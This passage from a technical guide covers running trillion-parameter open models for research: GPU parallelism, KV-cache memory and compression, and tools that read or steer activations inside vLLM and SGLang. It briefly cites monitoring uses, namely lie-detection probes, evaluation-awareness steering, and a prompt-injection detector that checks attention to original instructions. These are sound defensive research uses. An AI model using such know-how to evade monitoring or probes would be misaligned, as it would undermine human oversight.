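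From there, counts tend to double, because 64 attention heads divide evenly among 16 or 32 GPUs but not 24. Pipeline parallelism makes the intermediate counts possible. vLLM's developers ran Qwen3.8 in FP8 on twelve GB300s by giving each of three servers a third of the layers and splitting each of those layers across the server's four GPUs. They treat this as a fallback because they find tensor or expert parallelism faster whenever the number of GPUs is a power of two.

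### Kimi K3 on sixteen H200s

The official recipes for K3 concentrate on the newest GPUs, while many universities and smaller labs have older ones. In late July 2026, a user posted a detailed report to Moonshot AI's K3 page on Hugging Face, where most developers publish their weights. The user had run the model on two nodes of eight H200s each.

The model worked with SGLang, where the user combined sixteen-way tensor parallelism with sixteen-way expert parallelism. The weights took up 102.75 gigabytes on each GPU, compared with 98 if the checkpoint had divided evenly. SGLang's settings reserved 85 percent of each GPU's memory, about 120 gigabytes, for weights and stored attention data, which left about 17 gigabytes for the attention data.

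With a special vLLM build for K3, the weights took up 130.2 gigabytes per GPU on two nodes, which left too little memory for texts of useful length. Using four nodes should have halved the figure, but it fell only to 127.3 gigabytes. The user concluded that the software was copying a large part of the model to every GPU instead of dividing it. Copying probably isn't the whole explanation, because a copied part of fixed size would have to be about 35 gigabytes to account for the two-node figure and about 81 gigabytes to account for the four-node figure.

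A third layout used eight-way tensor parallelism and a four-stage pipeline on 32 GPUs. This reduced the weights to 47 gigabytes per GPU, but vLLM crashed during start-up. NVIDIA's guide to serving Moonshot AI's K3 now lists this layout for 32 H200s.

The vLLM project's pre-release recipe for Moonshot AI's K3 had marked the H200 as verified and recommended two nodes. It also recommended a setting that, according to the user, caused an error on H200s because it works only on newer chips. SGLang's developers had marked the H200 recipe that did work as unverified. In their current guide, only two recipes, both for B300s, are marked as verified on the final weights, and the developers have not remeasured K3's accuracy with any recipe in the guide. Researchers who rent a cluster for a new model should therefore allow time for failed attempts and run a benchmark with a known score before trusting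 the outputs.

For a single request, the SGLang setup generated 16.8 tokens per second, or one about every 60 milliseconds. The user attributed the low speed to the H200's lack of hardware for 4-bit arithmetic, which forces it to unpack the weights before using them. Reading the weights takes too little time to be the main cause. Even if each of K3's 104 billion active parameters took two bytes, each GPU would read only 13 gigabytes per token, which takes an H200 under 3 milliseconds. Communication between the two nodes probably contributed as well, but the report doesn't include a separate measurement of it.

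Running requests together helped a great deal:

| Requests at once | Tokens per second, all requests | Median time per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.8 | 28 seconds |
| 8 | 43.9 | 31 seconds |
| 16 | 76.9 | 43 seconds |
| 54 | 146.9 | 60 seconds |

At these rates, an evaluation with 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each would take more than eight hours if the researcher ran the prompts one at a time, and just under an hour if they ran 54 at a time. But K3 always generates reasoning before it answers, and that reasoning can be much longer than 500 tokens.

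### Sixteen GPUs or sixty-four

Moonshot AI's advice to use 64 or more GPUs is meant for serving many users, so it doesn't rule out running K3 on sixteen. Hyperstack explains that efficiency improves when more GPUs share fast links. Northflank, which helps customers deploy models, notes that Moonshot AI has not published a minimum.

The gain in efficiency comes from reading each expert once and using it for many tokens. K3 sends each token to only one in 56 of its routed experts. When 54 requests each generate their next token, an expert receives about one token on average, so the GPUs read its 33 million parameters to process a single token. To give each expert 100 tokens at a time, a company would need about 5,600 requests in progress, and enough memory to store the attention data for all of them. If the weights were divided evenly across 64 GPUs, they would take up only about 24 gigabytes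 of each GPU's memory, leaving the rest for users' requests.

Moving so many tokens between experts would overload an ordinary network. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 system connects 72 GPUs through NVLink, which Nvidia says removes this bottleneck. A company with thousands of simultaneous users can recover the cost of such a system. Two H200 nodes or one B300 node are enough for a researcher with a few hundred prompts, who would leave most of an NVL72 idle.

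### Disk, host memory and network

Downloading K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights takes about 21 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and three and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second. If the provider wipes the disks after each rental, the researcher has to download the weights again every time. Converting K3 to BF16 and keeping both versions requires more than 7 terabytes of disk.

Loading the weights from disk into the GPUs takes most of the start-up time. In the H200 deployment, the server was ready after 13 minutes, of which loading took a little over 11, at about 2.3 gigabytes per second. Each restart therefore wastes about three and a half GPU-hours across the sixteen GPUs, and researchers debugging an experiment restart often.

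Better loading software can shorten the wait. vLLM's developers cut the loading time for the NVFP4 version of Qwen3.8 from 545 to 306 seconds by changing two options. NVIDIA used a similar fast loader for its converted version of K3 and had the model running on eight B300s after about 18 minutes, while the default loader was substantially slower. However, the fast loader needs spare GPU memory. In the H200 user's vLLM attempts, it temporarily took up about 33 gigabytes per GPU, and the GPUs ran out of memory. vLLM also limits start-up time, and its recipe for Qwen3.8 raises that limit to an hour.

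Host memory, the server's ordinary memory, also affects restarts, because the operating system caches recently read files there and a second start can be much faster than the first. The 13-minute figure was for a start with the files already cached. A node that reads the whole K3 checkpoint needs more than 1.56 terabytes of free host memory to cache all of it. On a machine with less memory and a disk that delivers 1 gigabyte per second, loading alone would take 26 minutes.

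A model that spans two nodes also needs a suitable network between them. Lambda requires one that supports RDMA, which lets one machine write to another's memory without going through its processor. vLLM requires InfiniBand, the best-known example, for tensor parallelism across nodes. A researcher who rents two eight-GPU servers separately may get only an ordinary connection, so it is worth asking for a cluster.

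The H200 user also had to fix two problems unrelated to the model. The two nodes had different names for their network interfaces, and the software could not connect them until a script found the right name on each. Then the sixteen GPU processes all wrote compiled code to the same folder on a shared disk, overwrote one another's files and crashed. The user fixed this by giving each node a folder on its own local disk.

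## How much memory do long texts and long reasoning add?

On the sixteen H200s that ran Kimi K3, the weights left about 17 gigabytes of usable memory per GPU. The KV cache has to fit in that space, which limits how long a text can be and how many texts the GPUs can process at once.

### What the cache stores

An attention block turns each token's vector into shorter vectors called queries, keys and values. To process a new token, the model compares the token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and takes the weighted average of the values. The KV cache stores each token's key and value, which stay the same as the text grows because they depend only on that token and the ones before it.

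An attention block does this many times in parallel, once per head. In the original transformer design, every head has its own keys and values. The cache then takes up, per token:

2 (a key and a value) × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with 128 attention heads each. If every head stored its own 128-number key and 128-number value for each token, at two bytes per number, the model would need 8.3 megabytes per token, or more than a terabyte for a text of 131,072 tokens, the longest it accepts.

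Meta avoided this with grouped-query attention, in which groups of heads share keys and values. Llama's 128 heads form eight groups of sixteen, so the cache needs only eight sets of keys and values per layer. The cache then takes 2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes per token, or 68 gigabytes for the longest text, which is still most of an H100's memory.

### Latent attention

DeepSeek-V3 uses multi-head latent attention. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) explains that a matrix compresses the keys and values of all heads into one short vector, and the serving engine stores only that vector. Each head then uses its own matrices to recover its keys and values from the vector. DeepSeek trained these matrices with the rest of the model, so the compression is part of the model's design and loses nothing compared with the model as trained.

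The stored vector has 512 numbers, plus 64 that encode the token's position. With 61 layers and 2 bytes per number, the cache takes 61 × 576 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token, or about 9 gigabytes for a text of 131,072 tokens. Each layer takes 1,152 bytes per token, compared with 65,536 if it stored separate keys and values for each head, according to *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026).

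### Linear attention in Kimi K3

Both designs reduce the memory needed per token, but the cache still grows with every token. Kimi K3 avoids that growth in 69 of its 93 layers by using a form of linear attention called Kimi Delta Attention. The other 24 layers use latent attention.

A linear-attention head keeps one matrix S of fixed size (128 by 128 in K3) instead of a list of earlier tokens, and updates it with each new token. In the simplest version, a token with key k and value v changes S to S + kvᵀ, and a later token with query q reads out Sᵀq. This version can only add, so if one token stores the value 1 and a later token stores the value 4 under the same key, looking up that key returns 5.

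K3's version corrects for this in two steps:

1. It shrinks the rows of S by factors that the model computes from the current token, so that old contents fade. Call the result S̃.
2. It reads S̃ᵀk, the value already stored under the new key, and writes only the difference: S = S̃ + βk(v − S̃ᵀk)ᵀ. With β = 1 and a key of length 1, the new value fully replaces the old one, so the example returns 4.

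The matrix can keep at most 128 keys completely separate, because a 128-dimensional space has only 128 directions at right angles to one another. In a long text, stored values inevitably leak into each other. The 24 latent-attention layers compensate by keeping an entry for every token. A linear-attention layer also has no stored list of weights over earlier tokens, so interpretability researchers can't simply look up which token it attended to.

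LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) puts the matrices at 64 kilobytes per head, or four bytes per number. With 96 heads in each of 69 layers, they take 434 megabytes per text, or 54 megabytes on each of eight GPUs, however long the text is. In a walkthrough of Moonshot AI's K3, SGLang's developers estimate that a text of a million tokens would need about 105 gigabytes of cache per GPU if all 93 layers used latent attention. K3's actual mix of layers needs about 27 gigabytes per GPU.

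### Checking K3's cache against a measurement

The configuration file Moonshot AI published with K3 lists a compressed vector of 512 numbers and a positional part of 64, for a total of 576. The predicted memory use is therefore 24 × 576 × 2 = 27,648 bytes per token.

The user who ran K3 on sixteen H200s reported, on Moonshot AI's K3 page, a cache pool of 7.95 GB per GPU with room for 308,608 tokens. That is 25,761 bytes per token, 7 percent less than predicted. The software evidently printed gibibytes (units of 2³⁰ bytes) and labelled them GB, because the predicted cache size for 308,608 tokens is 8.53 billion bytes, or 7.95 gibibytes.

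The agreement also shows that the engine stores the 64 positional numbers. It could have left them out, since K3 doesn't use the positional encoding they were designed for, but the pool would then have measured 7.06 gibibytes.

The measurement also shows that each of the sixteen GPUs had a pool for the same 308,608 tokens. If the GPUs had divided the cache among themselves, pools of this size would have held 4.9 million tokens. K3 can in principle read a text of about a million tokens, but this setup limited it to 308,608.

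### Why every GPU stores the same cache

Tensor parallelism divides attention blocks by heads, so each of eight GPUs can store one of Llama's eight sets of keys and values per layer. With sixteen GPUs, each set is stored on two GPUs. In latent attention, all heads read the same compressed vector, so every GPU needs a full copy.

On eight GPUs, Llama stores 64,512 bytes per token on each GPU and DeepSeek-V3 stores 70,272, even though Llama's cache is seven times as large in total.

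Decode context parallelism solves the problem by dividing the cache by token position instead, so that each GPU stores the cache for some of the positions. GPU r computes the weighted average o_r of the values it holds and the sum Z_r of its exponentiated scores. The GPUs then combine their results as (Z₁o₁ + Z₂o₂ + …) ÷ (Z₁ + Z₂ + …), which equals the average one GPU would compute from the whole cache, apart from rounding.

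Lee, Ha and colleagues tested this in *Efficient Decode Context Parallelism with vLLM for Long Context Workloads* (2026), running Kimi K2.6, which also uses latent attention, on eight B200s. Half of their requests had more than about 67,000 tokens. With ordinary tensor parallelism, the cache was full at 64 simultaneous requests, and the system produced at most about 1,863 tokens per second per GPU. With the cache split by position, the system handled 512 simultaneous requests at 6,091 tokens per second per GPU and used 82 percent of the cache.

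In K3, the split applies only to the 24 latent-attention layers. The linear-attention matrices have no token positions to divide, and tensor parallelism already spreads their heads over the GPUs.

### Two hundred reasoning traces

Suppose a researcher wants 200 reasoning traces of 50,000 tokens each, or 10 million tokens in all. The table below assumes that the GPUs are H200s and that the engine can use 85 percent of each GPU's memory for weights and cache, as in the K3 deployment. The K3 figure for tensor parallelism comes from the measured pool, and the others are calculated.

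| Model | GPUs | Cache per trace | Full-length traces at once, tensor parallelism | The same, cache split by position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, BF16 | 8 | 25.8 GB | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, FP8 | 8 | 25.8 GB | 21 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V3, FP8 | 8 | 3.5 GB | 10 | 81 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 | 1.4 GB + 0.4 GB fixed | 6 | about 87 |

For Llama in BF16, the weights take 101 gigabytes of each GPU and leave about 18.6 for traces. Each trace takes 3.2 gigabytes per GPU, so five fit at once and the other 195 wait. Storing the weights in FP8 halves their size and makes room for four times as many traces. Splitting traces by position doesn't help Llama on eight GPUs because the GPUs hold no duplicate data.

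K3 has the smallest cache of the three but runs only six traces at once, because its weights leave little room and every GPU stores a full copy of the cache. Part of the 17 gigabytes is also used for something other than the cache, presumably the linear-attention matrices, for which SGLang sets aside a separate pool at start-up. According to LMSYS, each request reserves at least four copies of its matrices, one to work on and the rest for saving and restoring earlier states. An optional setting merges the two pools, which should make room for about 11 traces. The table's figure of 87 assumes the merged pool and a cache split over all sixteen GPUs, which nobody appears to have tested on H200s.

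K3 would need several days to generate 10 million tokens if it ran six traces at a time. Based on the H200 user's measurements, six simultaneous requests should produce about 37 tokens per second in total, which would take about 75 hours. At the speed the same GPUs reached with 54 short requests, it would take 19 hours. Long traces would run somewhat slower than these measurements, which used 512-token answers.

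An engine can start new traces without waiting for a whole batch to finish. Traces take up little memory at first, so if their starts are staggered, the engine can run up to about twice as many at once as would fit at full length. If it admits too many, it runs out of memory as they grow and has to remove some, then recompute their caches later.

Even when the cache fits in memory, reading it slows decoding. At each step, the GPUs read the weights once for all traces, but they must also read a separate cache for each trace (Singh, 2026, *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*). With 21 full-length traces on Llama in FP8, the GPUs would read 542 gigabytes of cache and 405 gigabytes of weights per step.

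Researchers who only run existing texts through the model to collect activations mostly avoid these limits, because they need each text's cache only during prefill and can discard it before the next text.

### Savings that leave the computation unchanged

Older engines reserved cache space for the longest possible answer, which left 60 to 80 percent of the cache memory unused, according to Singh. Current engines allocate small blocks, typically of 16 tokens, as a text grows, and waste less than 4 percent.

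When texts begin the same way, storing the shared part once saves more memory. If the 200 traces all continue one 10,000-token prompt, Llama needs 5 gigabytes for one copy of the prompt's cache instead of a terabyte for 200 copies. In K3, each new token overwrites the linear-attention matrices, so the engine has to save a copy of them at the end of the shared part and start every trace from that copy. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes saving such copies at the ends of prompts and at chosen intervals, for example every 32,000 tokens. If a text branches off between two saved points, the engine has to recompute the tokens since the earlier one.

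Runs can share the cache for a common stretch of text without changing the results only if the model processes that text identically in each run. If a researcher steers the model in some runs, those runs can't reuse a prompt's cache from an unsteered run, because its keys and values were computed without steering.

The engine can also move a paused trace's cache to host memory and bring it back unchanged. A 50,000-token Llama trace has 3.2 gigabytes of cache on each GPU, which takes about 50 milliseconds to transfer over a 64-gigabyte-per-second link. That delay is negligible once per pause but would be far too long for a running trace, because the GPU has to read the whole cache for every new token. An H100 can read it from its own memory in about a millisecond.

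LMSYS tested this limit on eight GB300s by replaying coding-agent sessions on K3, with host memory available throughout. With tensor parallelism, throughput collapsed at 16 simultaneous sessions because the active sessions no longer fit in GPU memory. With the cache split by position, throughput was still rising at 48 sessions, where it reached 541 tokens per second.

### Shorter limits

Lowering the maximum length of a reasoning trace saves a proportional amount of memory without changing the tokens the model produces before the limit. However, the limit mostly removes or spoils answers to harder problems, which tend to need longer reasoning.

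In *Not All Bits Are Equal*, Kim, Ewer and colleagues (2025) varied the token limit from 2,000 to 30,000 on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. When a model reached the limit, they prompted it for its final answer. For each total amount of memory, they looked for the combination of model and limit that was most accurate on AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems. Above 10 gigabytes, the best combinations consistently allowed more than 20,000 tokens. A researcher who cuts the 50,000-token traces to 10,000 would fit five times as many on the GPUs, but might measure a noticeably weaker model.

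### Storing the cache with fewer bits

An 8-bit cache takes half the memory, so Llama in BF16 could run 11 of the traces at once instead of 5. But it also rounds every stored key and value. The model uses these rounded numbers to compute the keys and values of later tokens, so errors can accumulate over the tens of thousands of steps in long reasoning.

Most measured losses from an 8-bit cache are small, but some are large. *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) tested the two FP8 cache formats in vLLM on reasoning models. The models with 14 and 32 billion parameters kept nearly all of their original performance, while the one with 7 billion lost almost all of it. A researcher who tests a method on the small model could therefore blame the method for a failure caused by the cache format.

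A 4-bit cache usually loses slightly more accuracy. *Spend Bytes on Breadth* (Li, 2026) tested three reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics and science problems, and accuracy with a 4-bit cache stayed within 5.5 percentage points of accuracy with the full-precision cache. *Kitty* (2025) found that 4 bits largely preserve accuracy, but that the existing 2-bit method reduced it substantially on reasoning tasks. Storing an eighth to a quarter of the key channels (individual positions within the key vectors) at higher precision often recovered most of that loss. *KVarN* (2026) traces much of the loss to a few large errors in the scaling of tokens, and reports nearly lossless results at 2.3 bits per number after correcting the scaling.

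The errors also depend on what the model is writing. *ThinKV* (2025) divided the output of a 70-billion-parameter model into types of passage and lowered the cache's precision for one type at a time. Reasoning passages were the most sensitive, because of their cached keys, while passages where the model changed direction tolerated 2-bit precision.

These models all store ordinary keys and values. DeepSeek-V3 and K3 instead store an already compressed vector that all heads share, so an error in it affects every head, and the results may not carry over to them. A low-precision cache is nevertheless becoming normal for some large models. vLLM's recommended command for DeepSeek V4 Flash sets an FP8 cache, so a researcher who copies the command gets one without asking for it.

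### Evicting tokens

Eviction deletes the cache entries of tokens that seem unimportant, usually those that have received little attention from recent tokens. It saves the most memory but also changes the computation the most, because the model can't recover a deleted entry if it later returns to an earlier step.

Li tested eviction on Qwen3-8B with very small caches. The prompt stayed complete, but of everything the model had written, each head could keep only the memory equivalent of 512 or 1,024 tokens. Li compared this with a mixed method that stores entries at 2 bits and can therefore keep several times as many in the same space. The accuracy on AIME25 was:

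| Cache | 512-token budget | 1,024-token budget |
|---|---|---|
| Eviction only | 5.8% | 11.7% |
| 2 bits plus eviction | 41.2% | 62.9% |
| Full cache | 65.4% | 65.4% |

Much of the loss came from traces that never reached an answer. With the smaller budget, 91 percent of Qwen3-8B's traces on AIME problems ran to the 32,000-token limit under eviction, compared with 40 percent under the mixed method and about 10 percent with the full cache. In one run, the model found the right answer in the first tenth of its output and then rechecked it until it reached the limit. For a study of how models reason, this is worse than a lower score, because the loops would look like a property of the model.

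Choosing better which tokens to delete may help somewhat. *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes such loops to the deletion of unusually large values. Its method protects those values and deletes others partly at random, but when Li ran it in the same tests, it did no better than ordinary eviction. Keeping more tokens makes more difference. Kim and colleagues, who according to Li kept 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, found eviction competitive with quantization on the larger Qwen3 models.

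Researchers who have to compress the cache can run some of their problems with and without compression and compare the scores, the trace lengths and the share of traces that hit the limit. Measuring the error in the attention output on a few texts is quicker but unreliable. For Qwen3-8B, 4 bits gave a smaller error than 2, but 2 bits gave better scores. Li chose the precision by running 60 separate problems four times each. The standard error of that test was about 5 percentage points for two of the models, so a test this size would detect a collapse like Qwen3-8B's but could miss a loss of 2 or 3 points.

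## Can activations be read and changed at serving speed?

A model can generate text once it and its cache fit on the GPUs, but studying its activations also requires software that exposes them. Transformers, the Hugging Face library that many researchers use to run open-weight models in Python, makes this easy. It builds a model from PyTorch modules, such as an attention block or a single matrix. A researcher can attach a hook to any module, which is a function that PyTorch calls each time the module finishes. The hook can save or replace the module's output. The interpretability libraries NNsight and TransformerLens build on the same idea.

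But developers at UK AISI estimate that Transformers is roughly ten times slower than vLLM, and hooks slow it down further. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measured this overhead by running three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters in Transformers and copying activations from seven places in each layer to host memory. Ordinary PyTorch hooks added 34 to 60 percent overhead, and NNsight added 54 to 71 percent.

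vLLM and SGLang owe their speed to several optimisations, most of which get in the way of hooks. Newer tools work around them, and researchers can now read the residual stream of a trillion-parameter model at tens of thousands of tokens per second on a large cluster. Attention patterns and gradients are still hard to get from these engines.

### Why activations are hard to reach in a serving engine

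With continuous batching, an engine assembles a new batch for every forward pass. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) explains that the engine joins the tokens of all requests into one table with a row for each token. If a 300-token prompt arrives while two other requests are each generating a token, the table has 302 rows. Rows 0 to 299 belong to the new prompt, and rows 300 and 301 to the other two requests. A hook that adds a steering vector to the whole table steers all three requests.

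Chunked prefill splits long prompts into pieces so that they don't block other requests. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, the engine processes a 20,000-token text in pieces of 8,192, 8,192 and 3,616. The first row of the last piece is the text's 16,385th token, but a hook can't determine that position from the activations alone. If the engine reuses the KV cache of a shared opening, it skips those tokens and the hook never receives their activations.

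With tensor parallelism, the GPUs add up their partial results only at the end of a block, so a researcher who adds a steering vector to the partial results on eight GPUs adds it eight times. Once the GPUs have summed the results, each has the same complete residual stream. The researcher can then read any one copy but has to make the same edit to all eight, or the GPUs will continue with different vectors.

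vLLM also keeps the residual stream in two parts, the latest block's output and the sum of everything before it. A hook that reads only the first part records one block's contribution instead of the residual stream. *VERS* (2026), a paper on steering reasoning models, therefore edits the sum of the two, and in mixture-of-experts layers it does so after the engine has combined the experts' outputs. It also reports audits confirming that the vector went in at the intended tokens, which is a sensible check for any steering experiment in a serving engine.

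CUDA graphs interfere with Python hooks mainly during decode. Generating a token takes many short GPU operations, called kernels, and *Foundry* (2026) explains that launching them one by one from the CPU can take up a significant part of the total time. The engine avoids this by recording the whole sequence once and replaying it with a single command. The recording contains only GPU operations, with fixed tensor sizes and memory addresses, so a Python hook doesn't run during replay. To run the hook, the engine has to launch the kernels individually, which is called eager mode.

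When Blum and colleagues steered a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the average time between tokens was about 2.5 times as long with NNsight and 5.4 times as long with TransformerLens as in unsteered vLLM. They attribute the gap to eager execution, although TransformerLens also lacks vLLM's other optimisations.

The last obstacle is fused attention, which keeps hooks from reading attention patterns. An attention pattern lists how much weight each token gives to every earlier one. For a text of 10,000 tokens, one head's full pattern is a table of 100 million weights. At two bytes per weight, the 128 heads in a single layer of Llama 3.1 405B would need 25.6 gigabytes. Engines therefore use FlashAttention, a kernel that works through the keys in small blocks, adds each block's contribution to the output and discards the weights. The GPU never stores the full pattern, so a hook has nothing to read.

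### vLLM-Lens

UK AISI developed vLLM-Lens, a free plug-in for vLLM, after finding that other tools didn't support models such as GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, couldn't run them across several nodes, or were too slow. In a request, a researcher can specify which layers to record, or which vector to add and where.

In Cooney's *vLLM-lens*, the plug-in finds the right rows from a list that vLLM keeps for every forward pass. The list gives the requests in the batch and the row where each one starts. In the example above, the starts are 0, 300 and 301. If only the second request uses steering, the plug-in adds the vector to row 300 alone. It steers on every GPU that shares the layer but records on only one. The plug-in moves recorded activations to host memory, compresses them without loss and returns them with the finished text. It also trims surplus rows, because vLLM often computes a little past the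 end of an answer.

Steered and unsteered requests can therefore share a batch, so researchers don't have to run each condition of a control experiment separately. Experiments such as comparing an evaluation-awareness vector with an unrelated one then need less GPU time.

vLLM-Lens's developers tested the plug-in's speed by generating 1,000 answers with OPT-30B, an older Meta model that fits on one GPU, and recording the residual stream at one layer for every token. It was 8.1 times faster than Transformers, 10.6 times faster than NNsight's vLLM version and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens, but about 20 percent slower than plain vLLM with no recording.

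The comparison with NNsight was already becoming outdated when the developers published it. They had tested NNsight 0.6.3, and in a provisional test a newer version matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU but was 1.9 times slower on four. They also warned that they had tuned vLLM-Lens on the benchmark cluster and ran every tool with its default settings. But they expect vLLM-Lens to have a larger advantage in audits that mix steering, probes and ordinary questions, because it can process all of these in one batch.

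The test for larger models measured the time needed to evaluate three lie-detection probes on 371 samples. It ran on a cluster with four H100s per node, using tensor parallelism within nodes and, for the three largest models, pipeline parallelism between nodes.

| Model | Total parameters | GPUs | Time (minutes:seconds) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 2 | 1:58 | 0.07 |
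| GPT-OSS 120B | 120 billion | 4 | 1:56 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 16 | 3:22 | 0.9 |
| GLM-5 (FP8) | 744 billion | 20 | 5:43 | 1.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 16 | 4:26 | 1.2 |

A small probing experiment can take minutes once a trillion-parameter model is running. GLM-5 took longer than the larger Kimi K2.5, perhaps because it uses more parameters per token and its five-stage pipeline was harder to keep full with so few samples. The developers couldn't make the same comparison with NNsight, which ran out of memory on several nodes even with small models.

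vLLM-Lens's main limitation is that it covers only the residual stream. Researchers who want to hook anything else have to edit its source code, which the developers think coding agents can do fairly easily. For more flexibility without such edits, the developers recommend NNsight or TransformerLens.

### Hooks inside the CUDA graph

Another approach is to turn the hook into a GPU operation and add it to the model before the engine records its CUDA graphs. The engine then replays the hook as part of those graphs. IBM's plug-in vLLM Hook switched to this design in version 1, which Ko, Fang and colleagues released in November 2026 (*vLLM Hook v1*).

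The change addresses a serious weakness in an earlier version, which paused the model while copying activations to host memory. When Yu and colleagues tested that version with one request arriving per second, users waited 152 to 252 milliseconds for the first token, compared with 12 to 34 in plain vLLM, and each later token took five to eight times as long. Ko and colleagues say only that the decode slowdown with version 1 is small.

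vLLM Hook can record the residual stream, steer it, and save queries and keys. From the saved queries and keys, a researcher can recompute the attention pattern for selected heads afterwards. One of its examples detects prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a text the model reads, by checking how much attention the model still pays to its original instructions. For IBM's Granite 3.1 8B, it uses 41 heads and only the last token's query. That requires one row of each pattern instead of the whole table, so recomputing it is cheap even for a long text.

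OrigaMI, which Blum and colleagues built on vLLM, also puts its hooks inside the CUDA graph. They tested it with steering, probes and other methods on four models, the largest with 123 billion parameters, and throughput fell by 1.84 percent on average. With its hooks switched off, OrigaMI's outputs were identical to vLLM's. Simple steering with EasySteer, another tool that uses vLLM, reduced throughput by a similarly small amount, but more complex changes reduced it by up to 39 percent.

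OrigaMI's probes run on the GPU and return only a few bytes per request, so its small slowdown doesn't show that activations can be exported with little slowdown. vLLM-Lens, by contrast, moved every token's activations to host memory in its benchmark. When a researcher already has a trained probe, running it inside the engine saves time and storage.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) add more overhead. With one SAE running inside the engine, the average time between tokens rose by 2.6 to 9.1 percent, and with SAEs on five layers it rose by 13.5 to 42.8 percent. On Llama 3.1 70B, five SAEs also took up 11.5 gigabytes on each of four GPUs, which left less room for the KV cache and cut the number of simultaneous requests from about 50 to 35.

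Blum and colleagues modified FlashAttention to keep only the attention weights above a chosen threshold. The weights in each row add up to 1, so at most 100 of them can exceed a threshold of 0.01. The kernel can't compute a weight's final size until it has processed all the keys, but the running total only grows, so a weight's share of it can only shrink. The kernel can therefore discard a weight as soon as its share falls below the threshold. On Llama 3.1 8B with prompts of about 16,000 tokens, this reduced throughput by 5.2 percent, compared with 19.9 percent for recomputing the weights. The method suits studies of the tokens a head attends to most, but not studies of attention spread thinly over thousands of tokens.

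Yu and colleagues' own tool, DMI-Lib, copies activations into a reserved area of GPU memory and moves them to the host in the background. It can read almost anything except attention patterns, but it can't change activations. In their tests with Transformers, it added 0.4 to 6.8 percent overhead. They also found that on a small Qwen3 model in BF16, recording the residual stream left the output bit-for-bit identical, while recording queries or keys changed it slightly because the hook kept the compiler from merging some steps.

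### A logit lens across four GPUs

The logit lens shows which token a model seems to favour partway through its computation. It takes the residual stream after an intermediate layer and applies the final matrix, which normally turns only the last layer's output into token scores. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) shows the logit lens working with tensor parallelism on four A6000s, older GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each.

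Their system records each new token's activations at every layer during generation, then applies the final matrix to all of them once the answer is complete. On Llama 3.1 8B, it processed 20 to 25 tokens per second. Their reimplementation of an earlier logit-lens tool processed only 0.6, because it ran the model again for each layer. The speed-up of up to 41 times comes mainly from avoiding this repeated work, so a researcher who already records all layers in one pass shouldn't expect the same gain.

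The system sustained about 20 tokens per second on Llama 3.1 70B. It could also steer the model, and steering vectors applied at layer 35 shifted the model's answers to multiple-choice questions much more than those applied at early layers.

Some of the paper's figures are questionable. One throughput table still has a note to replace dummy values. The time for 1,500 tokens on the 70-billion-parameter model is 75 seconds in the text but 61.3 in a table, and only 75 fits the stated 20 tokens per second. The steering results list layers 35 and 62 for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. The method is sound, but the paper is weak evidence for exactly how fast it runs or which layer is best to steer.

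The lens also converts scores to probabilities using only the top few tokens, such as the top three. Those tokens' probabilities then add up to 1, which makes the model look more certain than it is.

### Three billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking

To train an SAE, the interpretability company Goodfire wanted activations for 3 billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. Collecting them at 100 tokens per second would take 347 days.

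Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how engineers modified SGLang to record activations. They used existing texts, including answers the model had already written, so they needed only prefill. This let them switch off CUDA graphs with little loss of speed. They recorded the residual stream at a single layer, just after the feed-forward block, where the GPUs have combined their partial results.

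The activations then moved through three stages, so that the model never had to wait for the disk:

1. The GPU copied them to a reserved area of its own memory, which is fast, and continued with the next layer.
2. A separate program thread copied them from there to host memory.
3. Another thread split each batch into its original texts, worked out every token's position, compressed the result and wrote it to disk.

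One node of eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second. At that rate, 3 billion tokens take about 60 hours on one node or about six hours on ten nodes. Goodfire's reported "overnight" run therefore corresponds to 80 GPUs, though a smaller lab could do the same work on one node over a long weekend.

The activations took up about 33 terabytes after compression. Kimi K2's residual stream has 7,168 numbers per token, the same as K3's, so at two bytes per number the uncompressed size is 3 billion × 7,168 × 2 = 43 terabytes, and compression saved a little under a quarter of that. The compressed activations from one layer take up about thirty times as much space as the model's weights would in FP8.

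Goodfire trained an SAE on this data and used its features to steer the model's reasoning during generation. The company demonstrated the steering but did not report how reliably it worked, so this work is better evidence for the collection method than for steering a model of this size.

### What to store

The space needed to store activations is the number of tokens × layers × numbers per vector × bytes per number. Activations from four layers of Qwen3-8B take 268 megabytes for a text of about 8,000 tokens (Schmitt-Ulms, *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*). The choice of which activations to keep matters much more for large models and long texts. The table shows the space needed for 200 reasoning traces of 50,000 tokens each from Kimi K3.

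| What the researcher keeps | Space for 10 million tokens |
|---|---|
| Residual stream after all 93 layers, BF16 | 13.3 TB |
| Attention pattern of one head, two bytes per weight | 500 GB |
| Residual stream after one layer, BF16 | 143 GB |
| Numbers of the chosen experts in every layer | about 30 GB |
| One probe score per token | 40 MB |

A sensible plan is to record activations from every layer for a few short texts, find the most useful layer, and record only that layer for the full set. Researchers who plan to try new probes later should save the activations rather than just the probe's scores, since otherwise they would have to run the model again.

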